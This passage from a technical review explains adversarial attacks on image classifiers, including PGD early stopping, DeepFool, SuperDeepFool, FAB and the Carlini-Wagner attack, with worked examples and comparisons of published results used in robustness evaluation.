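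A loss that has stopped rising doesn't show that a model is robust. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, and its average curve looked much the same for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracy. The step at which a network first misclassified each image distinguished the networks better.

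The late steps also repeat much of the same computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, found that the values inside a CIFAR-10 network soon changed little from one step to the next. Their attack recomputes a layer only when its input has changed enough. Adversarial training with this attack gave similar accuracy with 30% of the original computation.

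### Stopping when the attack repeats itself

Some attacks stop making progress. With a fixed step and no momentum, PGD's next image depends only on its current one, so an attack that returns to an earlier image will repeat the same moves forever. In the one-pixel example, the step of 0.3 made the pixel alternate between 0.8 and 0.5. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, often found such cycles on the edge of the L-infinity budget, where each step pushes the image out and projection pushes it back.

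Their program stores a hash, a short numerical fingerprint, of every change it has tried. It stops when the image is misclassified or a hash repeats. Unless two different changes share a hash, which is very unlikely, this gives exactly the same robust accuracy as running every step.

The savings varied widely among 12 robust models, with a limit of 1,000 steps per image and a step of ε/4:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in steps |
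|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% on one model, 90% to 92% on the others |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% on two models, 96% on the others |

The two CIFAR-100 models with almost no savings rarely produced a cycle within 1,000 steps. Running times mostly fell in proportion to the number of steps. With a limit of 100 steps, savings on several models were still 20% to 60%. These reductions come from images that resist the attack, since the attack used for comparison already stopped at the first success. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps. Several popular attack libraries do not check for success during the attack, so adding that check alone would save their users a lot of computation.

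The method requires a deterministic model and an attack with a fixed step size and no momentum. This excludes Auto-PGD, which changes its step size and uses momentum. Doldo's group tested only untargeted L-infinity attacks. Sign steps of equal size are likely to return to an exact earlier image, whereas L2 steps can vary continuously and may circle without repeating one.

Once an attack starts to cycle, more steps of the same size from that starting point won't help, but a different step size or starting point might. In the one-pixel example, steps of 0.3 cycle forever, but steps of 0.03 reach the target. A tester who detects a cycle can also restart from a new random point, though on CIFAR-10 this lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

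Doldo and colleagues also argue that fixed-step PGD often beats Auto-PGD. On a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they report 62.02% accuracy under PGD and 69.35% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. But Croce and Hein had already reduced the same model's accuracy to 61.74% using Auto-PGD with the same loss and budget, in one 100-step run. More restarts should not make the attack 7.6 points weaker, so the 69.35% reported in 2025 probably reflects a problem in how Doldo's group ran Auto-PGD.

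## DeepFool: stepping to the nearest linearised boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015, searches directly for the smallest change to an image that changes the classifier's label, with no budget, step size or trade-off constant to set. A fixed-budget attack would have to be repeated at many budgets to estimate how small that change can be. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear around the current image and moves the image to the nearest point where the approximation changes label. If the actual classifier's label hasn't changed, it repeats the calculation from the new image.

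### Two labels

Let f be the difference between two logits, so that the label changes where f passes through zero. Close to the current image xᵢ, f is roughly linear in the change r:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r

The right-hand side is zero on a flat surface, or hyperplane, and the shortest route to it runs along the gradient:

r = −f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

The length of this step is |f| divided by the L2 norm of the gradient. For a linear classifier, the same formula, with the weights in place of the gradient, gives the exact distance to the boundary. DeepFool takes the step, recomputes f and its gradient, and repeats until f changes sign.

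For an image with a single pixel, DeepFool's update rule becomes x − f/f′, which is Newton's method for finding a root. When there are thousands of pixels, the linearised equation has infinitely many solutions, and DeepFool moves to the one closest to the current image. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. Newton's method converges very quickly near a root, and Moosavi-Dezfooli's group found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, which made it much faster than the L-BFGS attack.

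*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) gives conditions under which the steps converge to the boundary. The image must be close enough to the boundary, and the gradient around the image must not become too small or change too quickly. These conditions do not guarantee that the steps reach the closest boundary point.

### Many labels

With more than two labels, DeepFool also has to decide which boundary to approach. Each round goes as follows:

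1. For every other label k, compute the gap between its logit and the original label's logit, and the difference wₖ between the gradients of those two logits.
2. Divide the size of each gap by ‖wₖ‖ to estimate the distance to that label.
3. Choose the label with the smallest estimate.
4. Move the image by |gap|·wₖ/‖wₖ‖² for that label.
5. Stop if the classifier now gives any label other than the original one. Otherwise, start another round.

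At the end, DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, because the steps can converge to the boundary without crossing it.

In the three-class example, the logits are linear, so the estimates equal the true distances of 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C. DeepFool therefore chooses B and moves to (0.52, 0.66), where A and B tie, so another step would have length zero. Multiplying the change by 1.02 raises B's logit to 0.02 and the distance to 0.204.

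Computing every logit's gradient takes one backward pass per label, or 1,000 per round on ImageNet. The CleverHans library therefore lets the user limit how many labels DeepFool compares, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Keeping only the labels with the highest logits can exclude the label with the nearest boundary, as the altered three-class example showed.

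For a general Lp norm, let q = p/(p − 1). The distance estimate becomes |gap|/‖w‖_q, and pixel j changes by

|gap| · |wⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wⱼ) / ‖w‖_q^q

With p = 2, this is the step above. With p = ∞, q is 1, so every pixel with a nonzero entry in w moves by the same amount, |gap|/‖w‖₁. This resembles a fast gradient sign step, except that DeepFool computes the step length instead of using a preset one, and it uses the gradient of a logit gap rather than of a loss.

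### Why the result can be too long

In the curved example, f(x) = x₂ + x₁² − 1 and the search starts from (0.5, 0), where f is −0.75 and the gradient is (1, 1). The first step adds 0.375 to both pixels and reaches (0.875, 0.375), at a distance of 0.530. There f is +0.141, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. The nearest point on the boundary is 0.442 from the start, so DeepFool's change is 20% longer than necessary, or 22% after the multiplication by 1.02.

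Most of the excess comes from overshooting. A search back along the same line finds the boundary at 0.457, the same distance as for the single L2 gradient step, and the remaining 3% comes from the direction.

More steps would not correct the direction. If DeepFool ignored the change of label and continued, f would fall from 0.141 to 0.0037 and then to 0.000003, so the image would reach the boundary almost exactly. But it would be 0.462 from the original, slightly further than the point the backward search found. Each step is the shortest move from the current image to the current hyperplane, and the calculation ignores the distance from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy for this reason and do not claim that it finds the closest point.

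DeepFool can also choose the wrong label. Suppose the curved example had a third label with a straight boundary 0.5 away from the starting point. DeepFool would estimate a distance of 0.530 to the curved boundary and 0.5 to the straight one, so it would choose the straight one even though the curved boundary is closer. Searching back along the line would not help, because the line leads to the wrong boundary.

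Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured DeepFool's overshoot and direction on real networks. The shortest change that reaches a smooth boundary is perpendicular to the boundary there, because otherwise moving along the boundary would shorten it. The change is then parallel to the gradient, and the cosine of the angle between them is 1. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.89 on LeNet, a small CIFAR-10 network, but 0.14 and 0.21 on two larger networks, where the change was closer to perpendicular to the gradient than parallel to it. On one of the larger networks, many of DeepFool's changes could shrink by about 10% and still fool the classifier.

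A backward search helps more on some models than on others. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reduced DeepFool's median distance from 0.19 to 0.16, while the group's improved attack reached 0.09. On one adversarially trained network, it reduced the distance from 1.36 to 1.13, while the improved attack reached 1.04. Overshooting therefore accounted for less than a third of the gap between DeepFool and the improved attack on the first network, but most of it on the second.

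An error that varies between models can distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam's group trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. With DeepFool, the measured median distance more than doubled when pooling was added, from 0.40 to 0.90. With the improved attack, it rose from 0.16 to 0.21. Both attacks ranked the networks in the same order, but DeepFool greatly exaggerated the difference.

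The same doubt applies to changes in measured distance during training. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary after each pass through the training data. When DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance fell during ordinary training, even late in training when the network made few errors. Adversarial training largely prevented the fall. These distances are upper bounds, so part of the fall could come from DeepFool becoming more accurate as the network changed.

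### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

SuperDeepFool adds a projection to DeepFool. After DeepFool has found a misclassified image x̃, the attack computes the gradient difference w there and keeps only the part of the change that lies along w:

x ← x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖²] w

Here x₀ is the original image. If the projection brings the image back into the region of the original label, the attack runs DeepFool again from the projected image and then projects the result.

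In the curved example, DeepFool's endpoint is (0.875, 0.375), where the gradient is (1.75, 1). The projection moves the image to (0.944, 0.254), which is 0.512 from the original. This is only slightly closer than DeepFool's 0.530, but the direction is now almost right. A search back along the new line finds the boundary at 0.442, which matches the true distance to three decimal places. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues add such a search at the end of their attack.

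Each projection multiplies the length of the change by the cosine of its angle with w, so it never lengthens the change. Projecting repeatedly without DeepFool steps in between could shrink the change to nothing. The group tried several ways of combining DeepFool steps and projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. One DeepFool step followed by one projection gave a median distance of 0.13, and one step followed by three projections gave 0.14. Running DeepFool until the label changed and then projecting once gave 0.10, so they adopted that version. They proved convergence for each operation separately but not for the combination.

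The projection made the changes much shorter at a modest extra cost:

| Model | DeepFool, median L2 distance | SuperDeepFool, median L2 distance | Gradients computed by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained for robustness | 5.31 | 1.37 | 43 and 52 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.26 | 0.09 | 14 and 25 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.31 | 0.09 | 23 and 37 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 1.36 | 0.80 | 34 and 49 |

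On the MNIST model, DeepFool also failed on 6.6% of the images, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them. The size of the gain on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network is less certain, because the paper gives DeepFool's median distance as 0.26 in this comparison but 0.19 in the test of the backward search, although both used the same architecture. SuperDeepFool's distance is about half of even the lower figure.

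The average cosine rose to 0.72 and 0.80 on the two larger CIFAR-10 networks. These values still correspond to angles of around 40 degrees, so the changes are far from perpendicular to the boundary. ReLUs may cause some of this misalignment, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit turns on or off.

For the L-infinity norm, the group replaced the projection with a step that moves every pixel by the same amount. The median distance fell from 0.031 to 0.019 on one robust CIFAR-10 network and from 0.043 to 0.027 on another.

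### FAB: staying close to the original image

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, took a different approach. Their attack, FAB, chooses the nearest linearised boundary as DeepFool does, but it pulls every step towards the original image and continues after its first success:

1. Find the label with the nearest linearised boundary.
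2. Project both the current image and the original image onto that hyperplane.
3. Take a weighted average of the two projections. The original's projection gets a weight of d/(d + d₀), where d and d₀ are the distances of the current and original images from the hyperplane, but never more than a set limit.
4. Go slightly past the hyperplane to make a change of label more likely.
5. If the label has changed, store the image if it is the closest success so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original.
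6. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then search along the line between the original and the closest success.

The limit in step 3 was 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein keep the weight low because the linear approximation is most accurate near the current image, and the original may be too far away for it to hold.

FAB also handles the box constraint better. DeepFool projects onto the hyperplane as if pixels could take any value, then clips them, which can move the image off the hyperplane. FAB finds the closest point that is both on the hyperplane and inside the box, using Hein and Andriushchenko's exact method for linear classifiers. If no such point exists, it goes to the corner of the box nearest the hyperplane.

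In the curved example, without the extra push in step 4, FAB's first round is the same as DeepFool's and ends at a distance of 0.530. The next three rounds end at 0.457, 0.453 and 0.451. Later rounds keep turning the change towards the nearest boundary point, and the distance approaches 0.442.

On an ordinary MNIST network, FAB's average L2 distance was 1.00, compared with 1.13 for DeepFool. On three CIFAR-10 networks, FAB's distances were 23% to 25% shorter. The largest gap was on an MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity attacks, where DeepFool's average was 4.95 and FAB's was 1.12. With an L2 budget of 2, DeepFool left that network with 91.6% accuracy, so a tester who relied on DeepFool would have called it robust. One run of FAB reduced the accuracy to 15.6%, and 100 runs from different starting points reduced it to 0.2%.

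FAB takes much more computation than DeepFool. Croce and Hein count two forward passes and one backward pass per round, so a run of 100 rounds uses about 300 passes and 100 runs use about 30,000. SuperDeepFool appears to reach similar distances with less computation. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' test on the adversarially trained ImageNet network, FAB's median distance was 0.81 after 900 gradient computations, and SuperDeepFool's was 0.80 after 49.

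Very large logits can stall attacks that use cross-entropy, but they don't affect DeepFool, SuperDeepFool or FAB, because rescaling the logits changes the logit gap and the gradient difference by the same factor. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, while FAB left 0.3%.

### Aiming DeepFool at a chosen label

The original DeepFool is untargeted because it steps towards the nearest label and stops at any change of label. Only two changes are needed to make it targeted, although the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* describes the attack as unusable with a target. The targeted version uses the target label in every round instead of the nearest one, and it stops only when the classifier gives that label. In the three-class example, aiming at C takes one step of length 0.3 to (0.123, 0.615), and multiplying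 the step by 1.02 changes the label to C. A targeted round also takes less computation, because it needs the gradient of only one logit difference.

As with the linear distance formula, a third label may have the highest score when the target's score equals the original label's. The next step then has zero or almost zero length, although the classifier still doesn't output the target label. Measuring the gap between the target and whichever label currently scores highest would avoid this problem.

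*Generating Targeted Adversarial Attacks and Assessing their Effectiveness* (Gajjar, 2022) proposed a version called Targeted DeepFool. According to *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* (Labib, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), the basic form steps towards the target's hyperplane until it succeeds or reaches a limit on the change to the image. A recursive form starts again from the altered image when the first attempt gets stuck.

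Labib's group developed their own version, Enhanced Targeted DeepFool, which also lets the user set a minimum probability for the target. They added this because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, where the classifier is unsure. Without the minimum, the target's average probability on ImageNet was 0.35. Requiring at least 0.90 raised that average to 0.94, but it also made the change to the image about 40% larger and raised the average number of rounds from 23 to 29.

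The extra rounds follow from the step formula, which uses the absolute size of the gap. Once the target scores higher than the original label, each further step increases its lead by roughly the current lead, so on a linear classifier the lead doubles every round. With a starting gap of 1, the factor of 1.02 gives the target a lead of 0.02. Seven doublings raise it to 2.56, enough for a probability above 0.90 if all other labels have negligible probability and the pixels stay in range.

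With random targets and a required probability of 0.95, the attack succeeded on 97% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and on 89% for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Labib and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer is more robust. But the attack needed 67 rounds on average for the transformer and stopped at 100, so some failures may only mean that it ran out of rounds. On CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool found almost the same median untargeted distance for a vision transformer (0.10) as for a convolutional network (0.09).

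Labib's group also compared their results with published figures for Targeted DeepFool, on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that trains one network on another's output probabilities:

| Dataset | Targeted DeepFool, success | Size of change | Enhanced version, success | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 2.28% | 96% | 1.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% | 11.00% | 94% | 6.91% |

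The sizes for the enhanced version are L2 distances divided by the largest possible L2 distance. Each group trained its own networks, so the table doesn't show how much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from the attack.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues made SuperDeepFool targeted by using a fixed target label in both the DeepFool steps and the projection. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it reached the target for 98.2% of images at a median distance of 0.22, twice the untargeted distance of 0.11. They could not explain the failures, though interference from a third label is one possibility.

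Fixing the label has other uses. According to Mickisch's group, Jiang and colleagues used a single targeted DeepFool step to estimate distances to the boundary, then used those distances to measure how much worse a network would do on new data than on its training data. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020), Vadillo, Santana and Lozano used targeted DeepFool against a spoken-command classifier, with at most 30 steps per attack. Untargeted attacks produce some labels much more often than others, which could alert a defender. Vadillo's group therefore found which labels each recording could reach within a distortion limit and chose among them at random, with probabilities calculated to give whatever overall mix of labels they wanted.

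Croce and Hein give FAB a fixed label for a different reason, to avoid computing 1,000 gradients per round on ImageNet. They aim each run at one of the highest-scoring wrong labels but count any misclassification as a success. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this version almost always found more adversarial examples than the original, which chooses the nearest boundary in each round. The original was almost always better on MNIST.

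## The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack keeps the penalty form of the L-BFGS attack, with one term for distance and one for misclassification, but changes the loss, the optimiser and how it handles the box constraint. Unlike DeepFool, it is designed to produce a chosen label. The L0 and L-infinity versions use the same loss but limit the change in other ways.

### A loss that stops at the boundary

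Write Zᵢ for the logit of label i. For a target t, the attack uses the loss

f(x′) = max(largest logit other than Zₜ − Zₜ, −κ)

The first entry is the target's margin with its sign reversed. The second contains the confidence parameter κ (kappa), which is zero unless the attacker wants the target label to do more than just win. With κ = 0, the loss falls as the target's score approaches the highest score among the other labels, reaches zero when the two are equal, and stays at zero when the target's score is higher. A function with this shape is called a hinge.

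The attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′)

The trade-off constant c now multiplies the loss, as K did in Tabacof and Valle's version of L-BFGS. A larger c pushes the image harder towards the target but lets it move further from the original, so the attacker wants the smallest c that succeeds.

In the three-class example, moving a distance d straight towards B gives the objective

d² + c·max(1 − 5d, 0)

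Before the boundary at d = 0.2, the objective's slope is 2d − 5c. If c is below 0.08, the slope reaches zero at d = 2.5c, which is short of the boundary, so the image keeps label A. For any c of 0.08 or more, the objective falls until the boundary and then rises, because only the distance term changes beyond that point. The minimum is therefore at exactly d = 0.2.

Cross-entropy has no such stopping point. It keeps falling after the label has changed, so a larger c always moves the image further. The table gives the distance at the minimum for each loss, with label C left out of the cross-entropy:

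| c | Margin loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 (still A) | 0.081 (still A) |
| 0.08 | 0.200 | 0.120 (still A) |
| 0.16 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.372 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.485 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.599 |

With cross-entropy, the attacker finds the true distance only if c is almost exactly 0.16. With the margin loss, any large enough c works, because once the attack reaches the target label it only minimises distance, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also explains. In the curved example too, the minimum is at the true distance of 0.442 for every c above about 0.435.

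### Asking for a wider margin

With κ above zero, the loss keeps falling until the target leads by κ. Setting κ = 1 in the example moves the minimum to d = 0.4, at the image (0.64, 0.82), where B's logit is 1. Reaching this minimum requires c to be at least 0.16. Values between 0.08 and 0.16 give an image that the classifier labels B, but with a lead smaller than κ.

Attackers raise κ mostly to make examples that transfer to other models. Carlini and Wagner leave it at zero when measuring distance. κ is in logit units, so the effect of a given value depends on the scale of the model's logits. If every logit in the example were ten times larger, κ = 1 would move the minimum only to 0.22.

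A large κ can also be impossible to satisfy. B's biggest lead in the box is 2.8, at (1, 1), so an attack with κ = 3 fails even though B is only 0.2 away.

### Replacing the pixels with unlimited variables

Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner chose, has no built-in way to keep pixels between 0 and 1. They therefore let it adjust a new variable w for each pixel and compute the pixel from that:

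x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so x′ stays in range for any w. A pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and a pixel of 0.4 to w = −0.203.

The drawback of optimising over w is that a pixel's sensitivity to w depends on its brightness. A small change in w changes the pixel value x′ by 2x′(1 − x′) times as much. This factor is 0.5 for mid-grey, 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, and zero for pure black or white. A pure black pixel would also need w to be minus infinity. This matters on MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white.

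Carlini's (2016) *l2_attack.py* avoids the infinity by moving every pixel very slightly towards grey before computing w. A black pixel then starts at w = −7.6, where the slope of brightness with respect to w is a millionth of the slope at mid-grey. w has to rise to about −2.3 before the pixel's brightness reaches 0.01.

Adam should handle such differences in slope better than plain gradient descent. For each variable, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, nearly every w moves by about the learning rate, which is 0.01 in Carlini's code, almost regardless of how steep the slope is. Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them much faster.

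Most later attacks use a different optimisation method from Carlini-Wagner's. In *AttackBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks, nearly all of the top-ranked methods rescale the gradient and reduce the step size as they run, and only a few use Adam or momentum.

### The complete attack

With the new variables, the full problem is to find the w that minimises

‖(tanh(w) + 1)/2 − x‖² + c·f((tanh(w) + 1)/2)

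No constraints remain. Around this search sits another one, over c. The following pseudocode uses the settings in Carlini's code:

```
best = none, low = 0, high = infinity, c = 0.001

repeat 9 times:
    set w so that (tanh(w) + 1)/2 = x
    reset Adam
    success = false

    repeat 10,000 times:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1)/2
        margin = target's logit at x' - largest other logit
        if margin > kappa:
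            success = true
            if x' is closer to x than best: best = x'
        loss = max(-margin, -kappa)
        take an Adam step in w to lower |x' - x|^2 + c * loss

    if success: high = c
    otherwise:  low = c

    if high is finite: c = (low + high)/2
    otherwise:         c = 10c

return best
```

With an exact inner search, the nine values of c for target B in the example would be 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.055, 0.0775, 0.0888, 0.0831, 0.0803 and 0.0789. The first success comes at 0.1, and the smallest successful value is 0.0803. Target C has a lower threshold for c, 0.046, even though it is further away, because its logit responds more strongly to the pixels.

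The attack keeps the closest successful example from any step of any round, so a run that drifts away later doesn't affect the result. If no step succeeds, Carlini's code returns an array of zeros, which is a plain grey image on its pixel scale. A tester who measures distances without checking labels would include that image in the average.

At two queries per step, the nine rounds use 180,000 queries for one image and one target. An optional check ends a round early if the objective improves by less than 0.01% over a tenth of the round's steps. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps on 92% of runs, so far fewer steps are often enough.

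Libraries often use lighter settings. The default in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* is five rounds of 1,000 steps, an eighteenth as many steps in total. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* suggests fixing c to save time. In the example, fixing c at 1 would be harmless, but with c fixed at 0.05 the attack would never reach B.

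Two tests that use the Carlini-Wagner attack can therefore differ a lot in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which summarises tests of 102 attacks on nine networks, reports large differences between libraries' versions of the same attack. Anyone reporting a result should give the library, number of rounds, steps per round, learning rate, κ and starting value of c.

### Why the smallest successful c

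Searching for the smallest c is useful even if every c above the threshold has its minimum in the same place, because an optimiser takes steps of finite size. Once the image crosses the boundary, the loss is zero and only the distance term acts. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, point out that this pulls the image back across the boundary, so it oscillates from one side to the other.

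A larger c makes the image swing further across the boundary. In the three-class example, suppose plain gradient descent works directly on the pixels with a step size of 0.01. The image is just short of the boundary at 0.2. With c = 0.1, the next step takes it to 0.201. With c = 1, the step takes it to 0.246, and it needs 11 steps to cross back. With c = 5, the step takes it to 0.446, and it needs 40 steps to cross back. Adam limits the size of each step, but it still has to undo pushes in the wrong direction.

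In the linear example, the image still comes back along the right line. On a curved boundary, a large c also makes the direction worse, because the first steps go where the loss falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. The image may then settle near a part of the boundary that is not the closest.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. When c was above 1 it always succeeded, but the changes were larger than necessary. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best c's distance in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. The best c is only the best of the values they tried, so these percentages don't show how close the attack came to the smallest possible distance.

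### Several starting points, and how close the attack gets

Like L-BFGS, Adam finds only a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner suggest running the search from several random points in a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. They report that this made the changes 12% smaller on average. Carlini's published L2 code omits this step and starts only from the original image.

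Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how close the attack came to the true minimum distance. They trained an MNIST network small enough for the exact solver Reluplex, with three layers of 24 units each and 97% accuracy. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 90 cases. In each case, they then used Reluplex to search for adversarial examples closer than the attack's, until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

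Because the solver works with linear conditions, they used L1 and L-infinity instead of L2. In L-infinity, it finished 38 of the 90 cases. On those, the attack's average distance was 0.042, and the average of the true minimum distances was 0.038. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the solver finished 81 cases, and the corresponding averages were 0.211 and 0.193. By their calculation, the exact solutions improved on the attack by an average of 11.6% on each network.

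The attack's average distance over all 90 cases was 0.063, so the finished cases on the ordinary network were mostly the easy ones. Some individual errors were much larger than the average error. In many cases, the closest example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the improvement ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target.

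In the worst cases, the first steps of the search had led away from the closest example. Gradient descent found it after a small initial push in the right direction, but a random push hardly helped. This makes geometrical sense because, with 784 pixels, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so few random starts point towards the minimum. The result is less encouraging than the 12% gain that Carlini and Wagner reported, though the networks and norms were different.

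If the attack did badly on an image for one target, it often did badly for the others. Attacking the same image with more targets is therefore a weak check on whether the measured distance is too long.

### Seven losses and three ways to handle the box

Carlini and Wagner chose the margin loss after comparing seven candidates, each with three ways of keeping pixels in range. They ran every combination on 1,000 random instances, with 20 rounds of search over c and 10,000 Adam steps per round. The results below are for MNIST with random targets and the tanh variables. F is a softmax probability, and softplus(a) = ln(1 + eᵃ) is a smooth version of the hinge function.

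| Loss | What it uses | Success | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| f2 | hinge on the gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| f3 | softplus of the gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| f4 | hinge on 0.5 − Fₜ | 55% | 4.03 |
| f5 | logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| f6 | hinge on the gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
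| f7 | softplus of the gap between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

The best objective, f6, is the margin loss with κ = 0. The mean for f2 is lower only because it excludes failed attacks, and f2 failed on most images.

Carlini and Wagner say the best and worst losses differ in quality by about a factor of three. Their results don't support their claim that cross-entropy is the worst of the seven. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with distances 18% to 34% longer than f6's across all combinations of target and box treatment. The losses built on differences between probabilities did much worse.

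Two of the printed formulas contain errors. Each loss should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier gives the target label, but f1 appears as 1 minus the cross-entropy, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. f5 appears as −log(2Fₜ − 2), which is undefined because the probability Fₜ never exceeds 1. The obvious correction, −log(2Fₜ), differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have given the same distances as f1. It is unclear which formula the experiments used.

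The distances may also be squared. For f6, the mean distances are 1.94 for the easiest target, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Their square roots are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that the finished attack achieved on MNIST in the same paper. If they are squared, cross-entropy's disadvantage in ordinary L2 distance is about half as large, around 12% for random targets with the tanh variables.

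The method of enforcing the box constraint made less difference. For f6 and random targets, the mean was 3.47 with the tanh variables and 3.41 with projection, which clips the pixels after every step. The mean was 4.11 with the third method, which lets the variables leave the box and clips them only when computing the objective. A variable that has drifted to 1.3 then counts as 1, so small changes to it have no effect on the objective, and its zero gradient gives the optimiser no direction back into the box.

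Projection was slightly better than the tanh variables in this case, but it can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, because clipping changes the position without updating their running averages.

### Why the probability losses fail

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how much the gradient's size changes during an attack. A single value of c has to balance distance and loss all the way from the original image to the boundary, which works only if the loss has a fairly steady slope.

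Carlini and Wagner measured the target class's logit along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one. It rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. An attack that uses the probability needs a very large c to move away from the original image, but once it has done so, the same c makes distance almost irrelevant. For f4, the average c found by the search was about a million.

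They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but there it doesn't fit. Take the three-class example without label C, and multiply the logits by ten:

| | Slope at the original image | Slope at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| B's probability | 0.0023 | 12.5 |
| Cross-entropy for B | 50 | 25 |
| Margin loss for B | 50 | 50 |

The slope of the probability grows by a factor of about 5,500, while the slope of the cross-entropy only halves, because taking the logarithm cancels the flat start. This agrees with Ozbulak and colleagues, who found that the gradient of targeted cross-entropy starts at full strength. Zhang and colleagues consider cross-entropy suitable for targeted attacks and object only to its untargeted form, which is nearly flat where the classifier is confident.

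Comparing f1 with f7 suggests a better reason for cross-entropy's longer distances. With two labels, f7 equals cross-entropy apart from a constant. With ten, f7 penalises only the target's strongest rival, while cross-entropy penalises all nine other labels. Yet f7 did almost as well as f6 and clearly better than f1, so the extra distance seems to come from penalising labels that already scored below the strongest rival. Replacing f6's sharp corner with f7's rounded one adds very little distance if the search over c is thorough.

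The comparison also explains why the instructions for Carlini's (2016) *nn robust attacks*, the published code for the attack, warn that the model must return logits, not softmax probabilities. If the model returns probabilities, the attack silently uses f2 instead of f6. In the comparison, f2 failed on more than half of the random targets, and such failures would look like robustness in the model.

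The attack is slow because of its repeated searches, not its margin loss. Ozbulak's group ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with several losses and found that 250 steps with the margin loss took at most about 6% longer than with the fastest alternative. When each step changed the image by the same amount for every loss, attacks using cross-entropy reached the target in the fewest steps, averaging 55 compared with 95 for the margin loss. The experiment had no distance term or search over c, so it measures how quickly each loss reaches the target, not how small a change the full attack can find.

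### Changing as few pixels as possible

The L0 norm has no useful gradient, because a pixel either counts as changed or doesn't. Carlini and Wagner get around this by starting with every pixel free to change and removing the least useful ones:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the altered image. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributes to the attack.
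3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

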